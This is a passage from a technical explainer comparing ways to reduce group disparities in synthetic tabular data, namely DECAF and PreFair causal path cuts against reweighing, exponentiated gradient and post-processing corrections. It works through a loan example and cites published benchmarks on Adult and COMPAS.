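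DECAF would draw an applicant's group, then district and income, then repayment. To cut the arrow from district to repayment, it feeds the repayment network a district drawn at random from the whole table instead of the row's own. The row keeps its original district, but repayment no longer depends on it. The owner can produce tables with different cuts without retraining the model.

### Three cuts

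The direct cut removes only the arrow from group to repayment and corresponds to fairness through unawareness. The admissible-path cut removes every path from group to repayment that doesn't pass through an admissible column, and corresponds to conditional parity. If income is admissible, this cut removes the arrows from group and district to repayment. The full cut removes every path from group to repayment, including the one through income, and corresponds to demographic parity.

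The following table shows the results for a lender who doesn't see the group column and lends when repayment is more likely than not according to the synthetic data. The last three columns show results for real applicants.

| Cut | Repayment gap in the synthetic table | Approved in groups 0 and 1 | Approval gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 56%, 2% | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Direct | 0.24 | 56%, 2% | 0.54 | 0.69 |
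| Admissible-path | 0.12 | 70%, 10% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Full | 0 | 100%, 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

Without a cut, the lender approves only high earners in the north. After the admissible-path cut, it approves every high earner, regardless of district. Among high earners, the approval rate rises from 80% in one group and 20% in the other to 100% in both, so the lender meets conditional parity. But the overall approval gap widens, because the share of high earners differs between the groups by more than the old approval rates did.

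After the full cut, everyone has a 51% chance of repaying. Group influences everything that predicts repayment in this example, so nothing in the table predicts repayment once the generator has cut all those paths. If the table had a predictive column that group didn't influence, the generator would keep the arrow from that column to repayment.

Removing the direct arrow between group and repayment sometimes requires removing a second arrow too. Suppose the table also had a credit rating that depends on both group and repayment. Among people with the same rating, group would then help predict repayment even without an arrow between them. *Supplementary Material for “DECAF”* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) therefore also removes one of the two arrows into such a column. It lists several other fairness definitions that consider only directed causal paths and usually require fewer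 cuts.

The owner can also choose the replacement value. Drawing it at random gives the 6 points for group 0 to 70% of applicants, whatever their real group. If those 6 points come from past discrimination, random values spread the disadvantage across both groups without removing it. Setting the value to "group 0" for everyone gives all applicants the 6 points. When van Breugel and colleagues added artificial discrimination to a credit dataset, both options removed it, but the fixed value produced better data.

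### Choosing the admissible columns and the graph

The data alone cannot determine which columns are admissible. The DECAF supplement shows this with two graphs of the same shape. One has a path from education through a résumé to a job, which most people would accept, and the other has a path from race through postcode to a loan, which is redlining.

In many cases, it is less clear whether a variable should be admissible. On Adult, van Breugel and colleagues treat occupation, working hours, type of employer and education as admissible, but not marital status or relationship. Yet sex discrimination can affect a person's occupation, and treating occupation as admissible preserves that effect. Whoever publishes the table makes this choice for every recipient. In the loan example, making both district and income admissible would make the admissible-path cut the same as the direct cut.

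The graph can also be wrong. If it lacks the arrow from group to income, the generator draws incomes independently of group, and the full cut leaves the arrow from income to repayment in place because income is unrelated to group in the graph. The synthetic table then has no repayment gap, but a lending model trained on it approves high earners, which produces an approval gap of 0.60 among real applicants.

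In a test on the credit data, van Breugel and colleagues randomly removed, added or reversed arrows in the causal graph. Removing arrows lowered the quality of the generated data, but adding or reversing them did not. They added only arrows that created no new indirect route for bias, so the additions don't show what happens when someone misjudges such a route. A wrong graph can reproduce the data's distribution exactly, because graphs with different arrows can describe the same distribution. Software can propose a graph from data, but Dahal and Kacker call this error-prone and say an expert often has to check the result, which makes it hard to apply to new datasets.

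### DECAF's results and their replication

The DECAF team trained a neural network on each synthetic version of Adult, with sex as the protected attribute:

| Training data | Demographic parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Real rows | 0.180 | 0.807 |
| DECAF, no cut | 0.198 | 0.781 |
| DECAF, direct cut | 0.054 | 0.765 |
| DECAF, admissible-path cut | 0.039 | 0.769 |
| DECAF, full cut | 0.001 | 0.672 |
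| DECAF, no cut, sex column deleted before training | 0.044 | 0.769 |

Deleting the sex column worked about as well as the admissible-path cut and required no decision about which columns are admissible.

The cuts did better than deletion on the credit data, where the team had artificially denied credit to one ethnic group and tested against the original decisions. The direct cut gave an AUC of 0.877 and a parity gap of 0.099. The best AUC after deleting the ethnicity column from another GAN's training data was 0.827, with a gap of 0.413. Deletion can make proxies look more important than they are. In the loan example, living in the north adds 20 points to anyone's chance of repaying. Without the group column, it seems to add 24 among low earners, because northerners are more often in group 0.

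Other researchers failed to reproduce that credit experiment. In 2022, *[Re] Replication Study of DECAF* reported that the published code was incomplete and that large sections had to be rewritten or added. The replication matched most of the data-quality results on Adult. Its fairness results on Adult agreed in direction with the originals, but the numbers were not comparable. The replicators had changed the credit experiment considerably, so their failure to reproduce it doesn't prove the original result wrong.

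Later comparisons also found DECAF's data to be poor. Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, tested five generators on three student datasets and concluded that DECAF balanced fairness and privacy best but had low predictive accuracy. Its good fairness and privacy scores may both be side effects of that low accuracy. The privacy score rises as the synthetic data moves further from the real data, and the fairness score, which averages three gaps between groups, is high for a classifier that does equally badly for every group.

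### PreFair: leaving links out of private tables

Statistical agencies mostly use count-based generators. One of these, MST, has a tree of links between columns instead of a causal graph. Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala (2023), in *PreFair*, adapted the admissible-path cut to such trees. Their criterion, justifiable fairness, requires that

P(Y | do(S = 0), do(K = k)) = P(Y | do(S = 1), do(K = k))

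for every set of columns K that includes all the admissible ones. The notation do(S = 0) means setting the group by intervention instead of observing it. If someone fixed the admissible columns, changing a person's group would then not affect the outcome.

A tree meets this criterion if every path from a protected column to an outcome passes through an admissible column. Links in the tree have no direction, and the generator may start sampling from any column, so PreFair requires the criterion to hold for every possible direction of the links. The graph doesn't have to be causally correct, because the aim is only to produce data in which group and outcome are independent given the admissible columns.

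Finding the best tree of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large table. PreFair's fast version lets an outcome link only to admissible columns or other outcomes. In one small example without noise, its tree has a total score of 24, while the best fair tree scores 30. A slower version searches for the best tree, but it has to measure every pair of columns, so each measurement gets less of the privacy budget. On Adult at ε = 10, its error for pairs of columns was up to 60% higher than ordinary MST's.

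In the loan example, repayment shares 0.062 bits of information with income, 0.061 with district and 0.056 with group. These values are so close that privacy noise could determine which link MST chooses. PreFair allows only the link to income. The repayment gap in its table would be about 0.17, compared with 0.12 after DECAF's admissible-path cut, because the counts of income and repayment still reflect that high earners more often live in the north and belong to group 0.

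Pujol and colleagues compared the fast version with ordinary MST at ε = 1, using a neural network tested on real data. The fast version's parity gap was about a third smaller on Adult, COMPAS and a larger census dataset. The gap between people with the same admissible values fell by 35% on Adult, 50% on COMPAS and 78% on the larger census dataset. Accuracy hardly changed on the census datasets but fell by 14% on COMPAS. Most people in the census data have low incomes, so a classifier can keep its accuracy while losing much of its ability to rank people. PreFair also accepts several outcomes at once, which helps agencies because each additional private release of the same records weakens the privacy guarantee.

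### Ten generators with the same cuts

*Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, September 2026) applies all three cuts to ten generators. Three are count-based (MST, PrivBayes and PrivSyn), and the team extended PreFair's approach to cover the other two cuts in them. Four are causal GANs, including DECAF. Two are new diffusion models with a separate small denoising network for each column. The tenth is TabPFN, which predicts each column from its parents. The team drew the causal graphs for Adult and COMPAS by hand, while the count-based generators select links automatically.

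They completed 2,640 runs, with three choices of protected and admissible columns per dataset, five random seeds and, for the six private generators, three privacy budgets. They compared each run with a cut to an otherwise identical run without one, because random variation between runs is about as large as the effects. The table gives the parity gap and then the AUC of a random forest tested on real people's data. It omits comparisons where the AUC without a cut was 0.6 or less, and it shows the private generators at ε = 10.

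| Dataset and generators | No cut | Direct | Admissible-path | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, count-based | 0.210 / 0.794 | 0.192 / 0.795 | 0.125 / 0.737 | 0.103 / 0.640 |
| Adult, causal GANs | 0.164 / 0.770 | 0.144 / 0.762 | 0.036 / 0.612 | 0.018 / 0.535 |
| Adult, causal diffusion | 0.159 / 0.805 | 0.159 / 0.805 | 0.039 / 0.622 | 0.025 / 0.493 |
| Adult, TabPFN | 0.200 / 0.846 | 0.200 / 0.842 | 0.081 / 0.655 | 0.056 / 0.489 |
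| COMPAS, count-based | 0.234 / 0.662 | 0.192 / 0.666 | 0.178 / 0.644 | 0.168 / 0.626 |
| COMPAS, causal GANs | 0.254 / 0.653 | 0.216 / 0.649 | 0.219 / 0.620 | 0.160 / 0.554 |
| COMPAS, causal diffusion | 0.218 / 0.647 | 0.156 / 0.633 | 0.159 / 0.601 | 0.137 / 0.515 |
| COMPAS, TabPFN | 0.338 / 0.693 | 0.226 / 0.676 | 0.225 / 0.633 | 0.104 / 0.536 |

The cuts reduced the average gap in every family, so the method doesn't depend on DECAF's design. The direct cut barely reduced the gap on Adult, although the DECAF paper reported a fall from 0.198 to 0.054 with the same cut. On COMPAS, the admissible-path cut left about the same gap as the direct cut in three of the four families.

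The largest reductions in the gaps came with the largest drops in AUC. On Adult, the admissible-path cut reduced causal diffusion's gap by three-quarters but also lowered AUC from 0.805 to 0.622. The full cut lowered AUC to 0.493, slightly worse than random guessing.

Golob and colleagues call TabPFN the best overall when no formal privacy guarantee is needed. Without a cut, its tables are nearly as useful as real data (an AUC of 0.846 on Adult, against 0.863). On average, the cuts remove more disparity from TabPFN's tables than from any other generator's, but TabPFN also started with the largest average gap. After the admissible-path cut on Adult, classifiers trained on count-based tables had a higher AUC than those trained on TabPFN's (0.737 against 0.655), though with a larger gap.

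Count-based generators also lost less AUC for each link removed. Under the admissible-path cut, each removed link narrowed the gap by about 0.03 in both kinds of graph, but lowered AUC by 0.014 in the count-based generators and 0.033 in the GANs and diffusion models. Golob and colleagues' explanation is that a count-based generator leaves the link out before fitting, whereas the others have to evaluate combinations of values that were rare or absent in the training data. In the loan table, 0.6% of applicants are northern high earners in group 1, but after a full cut with random replacement values, the repayment network receives that combination in nearly 10% of rows.

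The cuts barely changed the tables' overall accuracy. The average error for pairs of columns rose by 0.001 with the admissible-path cut and 0.003 with the full cut. But this average can hide a large change in the outcome, income, because only 14 of Adult's 105 pairs of columns include it.

The privacy budget made little difference to fairness. At ε = 1, 10 and 1,000, the average gap across the six private generators was between 0.09 and 0.13 after the admissible-path cut and between 0.08 and 0.12 after the full cut. For count-based generators, checking whether a link is allowed uses only the declared roles of the columns and the links already chosen, so the check uses none of the budget. One of the six private generators, a version of DECAF's GAN, gave everyone the same outcome in 47% of its runs. A classifier trained on such a table has no gap, so if the averages include these runs, they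 make the private generators look fairer than they are.

### The label-noise control

A cut can shrink the gap just by making the outcome harder to predict. Golob and colleagues measured this effect in a larger study of 11 datasets. They scrambled labels until the classifier had lost as much AUC as the cut costs, then checked how much of the gap had closed. The table shows this as a share of the reduction that the cut achieves:

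| Generator | Admissible-path cut | Full cut |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 82% | 98% |
| Causal diffusion | 75% | 96% |

A publisher who wants only a small parity gap could therefore randomise the labels, which requires no causal graph and gives nearly the same result as the full cut. In the loan example the results are identical, because the full cut and shuffling the repayment column both make repayment independent of every other column. TabFairGAN's strongest penalties had a similar effect in the experiments of Eitan and colleagues.

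The admissible-path cut has a somewhat larger effect than noise. If the shares from the larger study also held for the Adult dataset, the cut itself would account for about 0.02 of the 0.119 reduction with TabPFN and 0.03 of the 0.121 reduction with diffusion.

Parity doesn't have to add this much error. Zhao and Gordon's adversarial network, described in the section on costs, came close to parity on Adult with little extra error. A cut is cruder because it removes a column's entire influence on the outcome. Within group 0 of the loan example, 70% of northern high earners repay, compared with 30% of southern low earners. The full cut removes this difference too, even though it exists within a single group.

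Golob and colleagues report the noise control only for TabPFN and diffusion, not for the count-based generators, which lose the least AUC. They also report it only for the parity gap, although the admissible-path cut is meant to close the gap between people with the same admissible values. That conditional gap also fell in every generator family, but without a noise control it is unclear how much of the fall comes from the cut.

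### What a cut may still offer

Random noise weakens every connection to the outcome, while a cut removes only particular ones. After the admissible-path cut in the loan example, the lender treats high earners in the north and south alike, whereas moderate label noise would leave district as useful as income. A publisher who wants to keep redlining out of a table but allow lending by income has a reason to use a cut, even if the parity gap hardly changes. The publisher can also state which paths were removed, and the cut stays in the table when others use it, unlike a correction to the classifier.

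On COMPAS, the direct cut lowered AUC the least. It reduced TabPFN's gap by a third and its AUC by 0.017, and it reduced the count-based generators' gap by 18% with no loss of AUC. A recipient might achieve much of this by deleting the protected column, as happened on Adult in the DECAF experiments, but a publisher can't count on every recipient to do so.

Some recipients want to study the connections that a cut removes. In the fully cut loan table, high earners are no more likely to repay than low earners, and an economist who didn't know about the cut could mistakenly publish that as a finding about real borrowers.

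## Repairing the data or repairing the classifier

A publisher who cuts causal paths in the generator makes one decision for everyone who will use the table. The publisher can instead release an accurate table and let recipients correct for group differences themselves. Recipients can reweight the rows (pre-processing), constrain the classifier's training (in-processing) or adjust its decisions (post-processing).

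### Four later corrections

Reweighing applies the weights of joint balancing to the released table. In the loan example, repayers in group 1 and defaulters in group 0 count for more and everyone else for less. Income still predicts repayment, so a lender may approve mainly high earners. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) use the group column only in training, so a lender doesn't need it when deciding on a loan. They also describe a more drastic method, massaging, which changes the recorded outcomes of borderline cases.

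Exponentiated gradient treats training as a game between two players. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, write the stakes as

error + Σₖ λₖ · (violation of constraint k).

In each round, one player raises the penalties λₖ on the constraints that the classifiers so far have violated. The other trains an ordinary classifier on rows whose weights reflect those penalties. The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds, with close to the lowest training error the constraints allow. Suppose district is the lender's only column and the lender allows a parity gap of 0.06. The best mixture approves a random 90% of applicants automatically and applies the north-only rule to the other 10%. Its accuracy is 51.7%, compared with 57.8% for the north-only rule. This method doesn't need the group at decision time either. But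 the constraint applies to the training rows, and if those rows are synthetic, the gap among real applicants may be larger.

Reject-option classification changes only uncertain decisions. The lender chooses a band around its cutoff, such as predicted repayment probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. Within the band, the version in AIF360 approves applicants from the disadvantaged group and refuses those from the advantaged one. The textbook chapter *Post-processing Algorithms* justifies this on the grounds that bias is most likely to have influenced the ambiguous cases. In effect, the disadvantaged group has a cutoff of 0.4 and the advantaged group has a cutoff of 0.6. As the section on costs explained, the most accurate way to narrow a parity gap is to move the smaller group's cutoff further. A symmetric band moves both cutoffs equally, so it can lose more accuracy than necessary.

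Equalized-odds post-processing randomly changes some of a trained classifier's decisions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set four probabilities of final approval, one for each combination of group and original decision. They use a linear program to find the probabilities that minimize the harm from mistakes while giving both groups the same true-positive and false-positive rates. For the loan classifier from earlier sections, the solution with the fewest mistakes refuses a random 20% of the group 0 applicants the classifier had approved and approves a random 6% of the group 1 applicants it had refused. Both groups then have a true-positive rate of 0.69 and a false-positive rate of 0.11, but mistakes rise from 142 to 216 per 1,000 applicants. The parity gap falls from 0.33 to 0.17 but doesn't disappear, because the groups repay at different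 rates.

### Comparing the corrections on private synthetic tables

Angelozzi and Arcolezi published a benchmark of eight corrections in July 2026, using Adult, COMPAS, ACS income data from Utah and a simulated dataset with built-in bias. From each dataset, they generated private synthetic tables with AIM and MST at 12 privacy budgets, from ε = 0.05 to ε = 20. They compared four pipelines, training three types of classifier on original or synthetic data, with or without a correction. They used 20 random seeds and tested every classifier on held-out original records.

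The benchmark includes the four corrections above and four others. The disparate impact remover makes each column's distribution similar in both groups. Learning fair representations is the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues. Grid search tries a fixed set of penalties instead of using the game formulation from exponentiated gradient. Calibrated equalized odds tries to equalise error rates while keeping predicted probabilities accurate.

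With AIM's tables, the corrections had these effects on classifiers trained on synthetic data:

| Gap between groups | Average change | Share of comparisons in which it narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (equal opportunity) | −0.119 | 72.6% |
| Approval rate (demographic parity) | −0.088 | 74.4% |
| Accuracy | +0.020 | 40.0% |

To compare the three stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined usefulness and fairness in one score, where lower is better:

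√(½(1 − U)² + ½m²).

U is accuracy or F1, and m is the gap in approval rates or true-positive rates. Post-processing scored better than pre-processing in 72.8% of comparisons and better than in-processing in 79.2%. Its average advantages were 0.020 and 0.029, respectively. At 80% accuracy, narrowing the gap from 0.15 to 0.10 would raise a lender's score by roughly 0.02.

These percentages are based on the best method from each stage in each run, which for post-processing is the better of reject option and equalized odds. A lender has to choose a method before seeing the test results, so it may do worse. The 11,088 comparisons for each pair of stages come from only four datasets, so they are weaker evidence about other datasets than their number suggests.

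Methods within each stage differed a good deal. Reweighing steadily narrowed the parity gap but lost some accuracy, and it did less for equal opportunity. Learning fair representations brought gaps close to zero but lost the most accuracy, and it sometimes failed because its output contained only one outcome. Exponentiated gradient kept accuracy near that of an uncorrected classifier and narrowed the gaps moderately. Grid search and the disparate impact remover had little effect. Calibrated equalized odds was erratic, so the argument for post-processing depends on the other two methods.

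The post-processing methods may have succeeded partly because Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned them on real people's records, whereas the other corrections had only synthetic rows. The differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover those real records. When they repeated the tuning on private synthetic rows, reject option and equalized odds still did best, although the noise mattered more below ε = 1. They think post-processing does better because it works on the classifier's predictions and doesn't have to learn a correction from noisy columns and labels.

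The choice of generator also limited how much any correction could achieve. Classifiers trained on MST's tables were much less accurate than corrected classifiers trained on the original data, even at the weakest privacy settings.

Experiments on real tables also favour post-processing. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six datasets. For each test, they took the model with the most accurate scores and varied its cutoff for each group. This matched or beat every other method tested at every level of the equalized odds gap. They attribute earlier results that favoured newer methods to two errors. Researchers had required exact equality from post-processing but allowed other methods a small gap, and some of those methods had started from a more accurate model. To correct for the second error, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" each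 fair model by choosing the group cutoffs that make it most accurate, ignoring fairness, and compare these versions.

Theory also gives a reason to expect this result. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a model's predicted probabilities are nearly optimal, adjusting them gives a nearly optimal classifier under equalized odds. A model trained on a noisy synthetic table may be far from optimal, so the argument is weaker for such a model.

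Reweighing can still help with other generators. Liu and colleagues compared five generators, including DECAF, on student data and applied four repairs to each table before training classifiers. On Open University data, reweighing improved fairness by 17.7% with DECAF's table and by 11.5% with the real data. The largest improvement, 21.5%, was for CTGAN on law school data, where CTGAN had started with the lowest fairness score. No repair was best in every case, and some made fairness worse on a dataset of 395 students.

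### Path cuts against later corrections

Golob and colleagues added their three path cuts to Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark, using MST and boosted decision trees. The table gives the parity gaps on real people at ε = 10, averaged over five seeds:

| Where the correction acts | Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | None | 0.073 | 0.190 |
| Released table | Reweighing | 0.085 | 0.093 |
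| Released table | Disparate impact remover | 0.105 | 0.205 |
| Released table | Learning fair representations | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Training | Exponentiated gradient | 0.058 | 0.053 |
| Training | Grid search | 0.073 | 0.190 |
| Decisions | Reject option | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Decisions | Equalized odds | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Decisions | Calibrated equalized odds | 0.040 | 0.415 |
| Generator | Direct cut | 0.062 | 0.155 |
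| Generator | Admissible-path cut | 0.029 | 0.155 |
| Generator | Full cut | 0.006 | 0.148 |

The full cut left the smallest gap on Adult, slightly below equalized-odds post-processing. On COMPAS, equalized odds did far better than any cut.

However, every method's accuracy was within about a point of the majority baseline, except for learning fair representations, which fell further below it. The baseline is the accuracy of predicting the more common outcome for everyone, which is 76% on Adult and 53% on COMPAS. A classifier that predicts the same outcome for everyone has no parity gap, so a small gap in this table is weak evidence that a method combines fairness with useful predictions. The benchmark doesn't report AUC, which might have shown whether the classifiers could still rank people.

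The equalized odds result on Adult suggests that some of the classifiers had learned little. The base rates for men and women in Adult differ by about 0.20. By the formula in the section on metrics, a classifier that meets equalized odds exactly and has a parity gap of 0.015 must have a true-positive rate only about 0.08 above its false-positive rate. That difference is 0.57 for the corrected loan classifier and zero for random selection.

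The difference of 0.009 between the two best methods on Adult may also be random. At ε = 1 the order reverses, with 0.010 for the full cut and 0.009 for equalized odds. In another set of 15 runs on Adult, the count-based generators never linked a protected column directly to income, so the direct cut had nothing to remove. If that was also true here, the difference of 0.011 between the direct cut and no correction is random too.

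The result on COMPAS is clearer. Golob and colleagues explain that a later correction can leave a smaller gap when the private generator's graph has few links to cut. For example, a graph might link previous offences to reoffending but not to race. The cut then leaves that link in place, and if real defendants' records differ by race, the predictions will too.

### Who should make the correction

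Golob and colleagues argue for correcting the generator even where correcting the classifier afterwards leaves a smaller gap between groups. Most users of a public table have no contact with its publisher, and they can change or skip any correction the publisher recommends. If the generator is corrected instead, the correction is already part of the table they receive.

A publisher can also modify the real data before fitting the generator. *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) found that three of four differentially private generators often made classifiers less fair. Pre-processing the real data so that the generators produced more balanced classes reduced the unfairness without lowering accuracy. The MST generator's results were close to those from real data even without pre-processing.

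Real applicants' incomes and districts still differ between groups, whatever a synthetic table shows. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) describes a stricter arrangement, in which a data producer cleans both the training records and the record of each new person a data user must make a decision about. The user never receives the original columns, so the producer can give a regulator guarantees about the user's decisions. A bank that publishes a synthetic table cannot clean the records of other lenders' applicants in this way.

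Agarwal and colleagues object to using the same altered dataset for every learning algorithm, because in practice the resulting classifiers can still be substantially unfair. A recipient of the data knows what it wants to predict and which metric it has to meet, and can check the result on its own applicants. It can also aim for equalized odds, which a publisher can't impose on a table's labels.

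A recipient may lack the data for the best-performing corrections, though. Reject option and equalized odds both require each applicant's group at decision time, which US lenders generally can't ask for outside mortgages. Exponentiated gradient and reweighing don't require it at that point. To tune equalized odds, a recipient also needs accurate outcomes for people whose group it knows. If it has only the released table, and the publisher has cut the paths to the outcome, it will tune the correction to error rates that don't apply to real people.

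An altered table also misleads anyone who uses it to measure real inequality. In the fully cut loan table, a charity deciding where to offer debt advice would find no difference between the groups, although the real default rates are 40% and 70%. Reweighing avoids this if the publisher leaves the rows unchanged and puts the weights in a separate column, so that lenders can apply them and researchers can ignore them.

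The publisher could also release an accurate table alongside the altered one. DECAF can generate both without retraining, while a second PreFair table would normally use more of the privacy budget. But lenders could then train on the accurate table, so the publisher would again depend on them to correct their classifiers.
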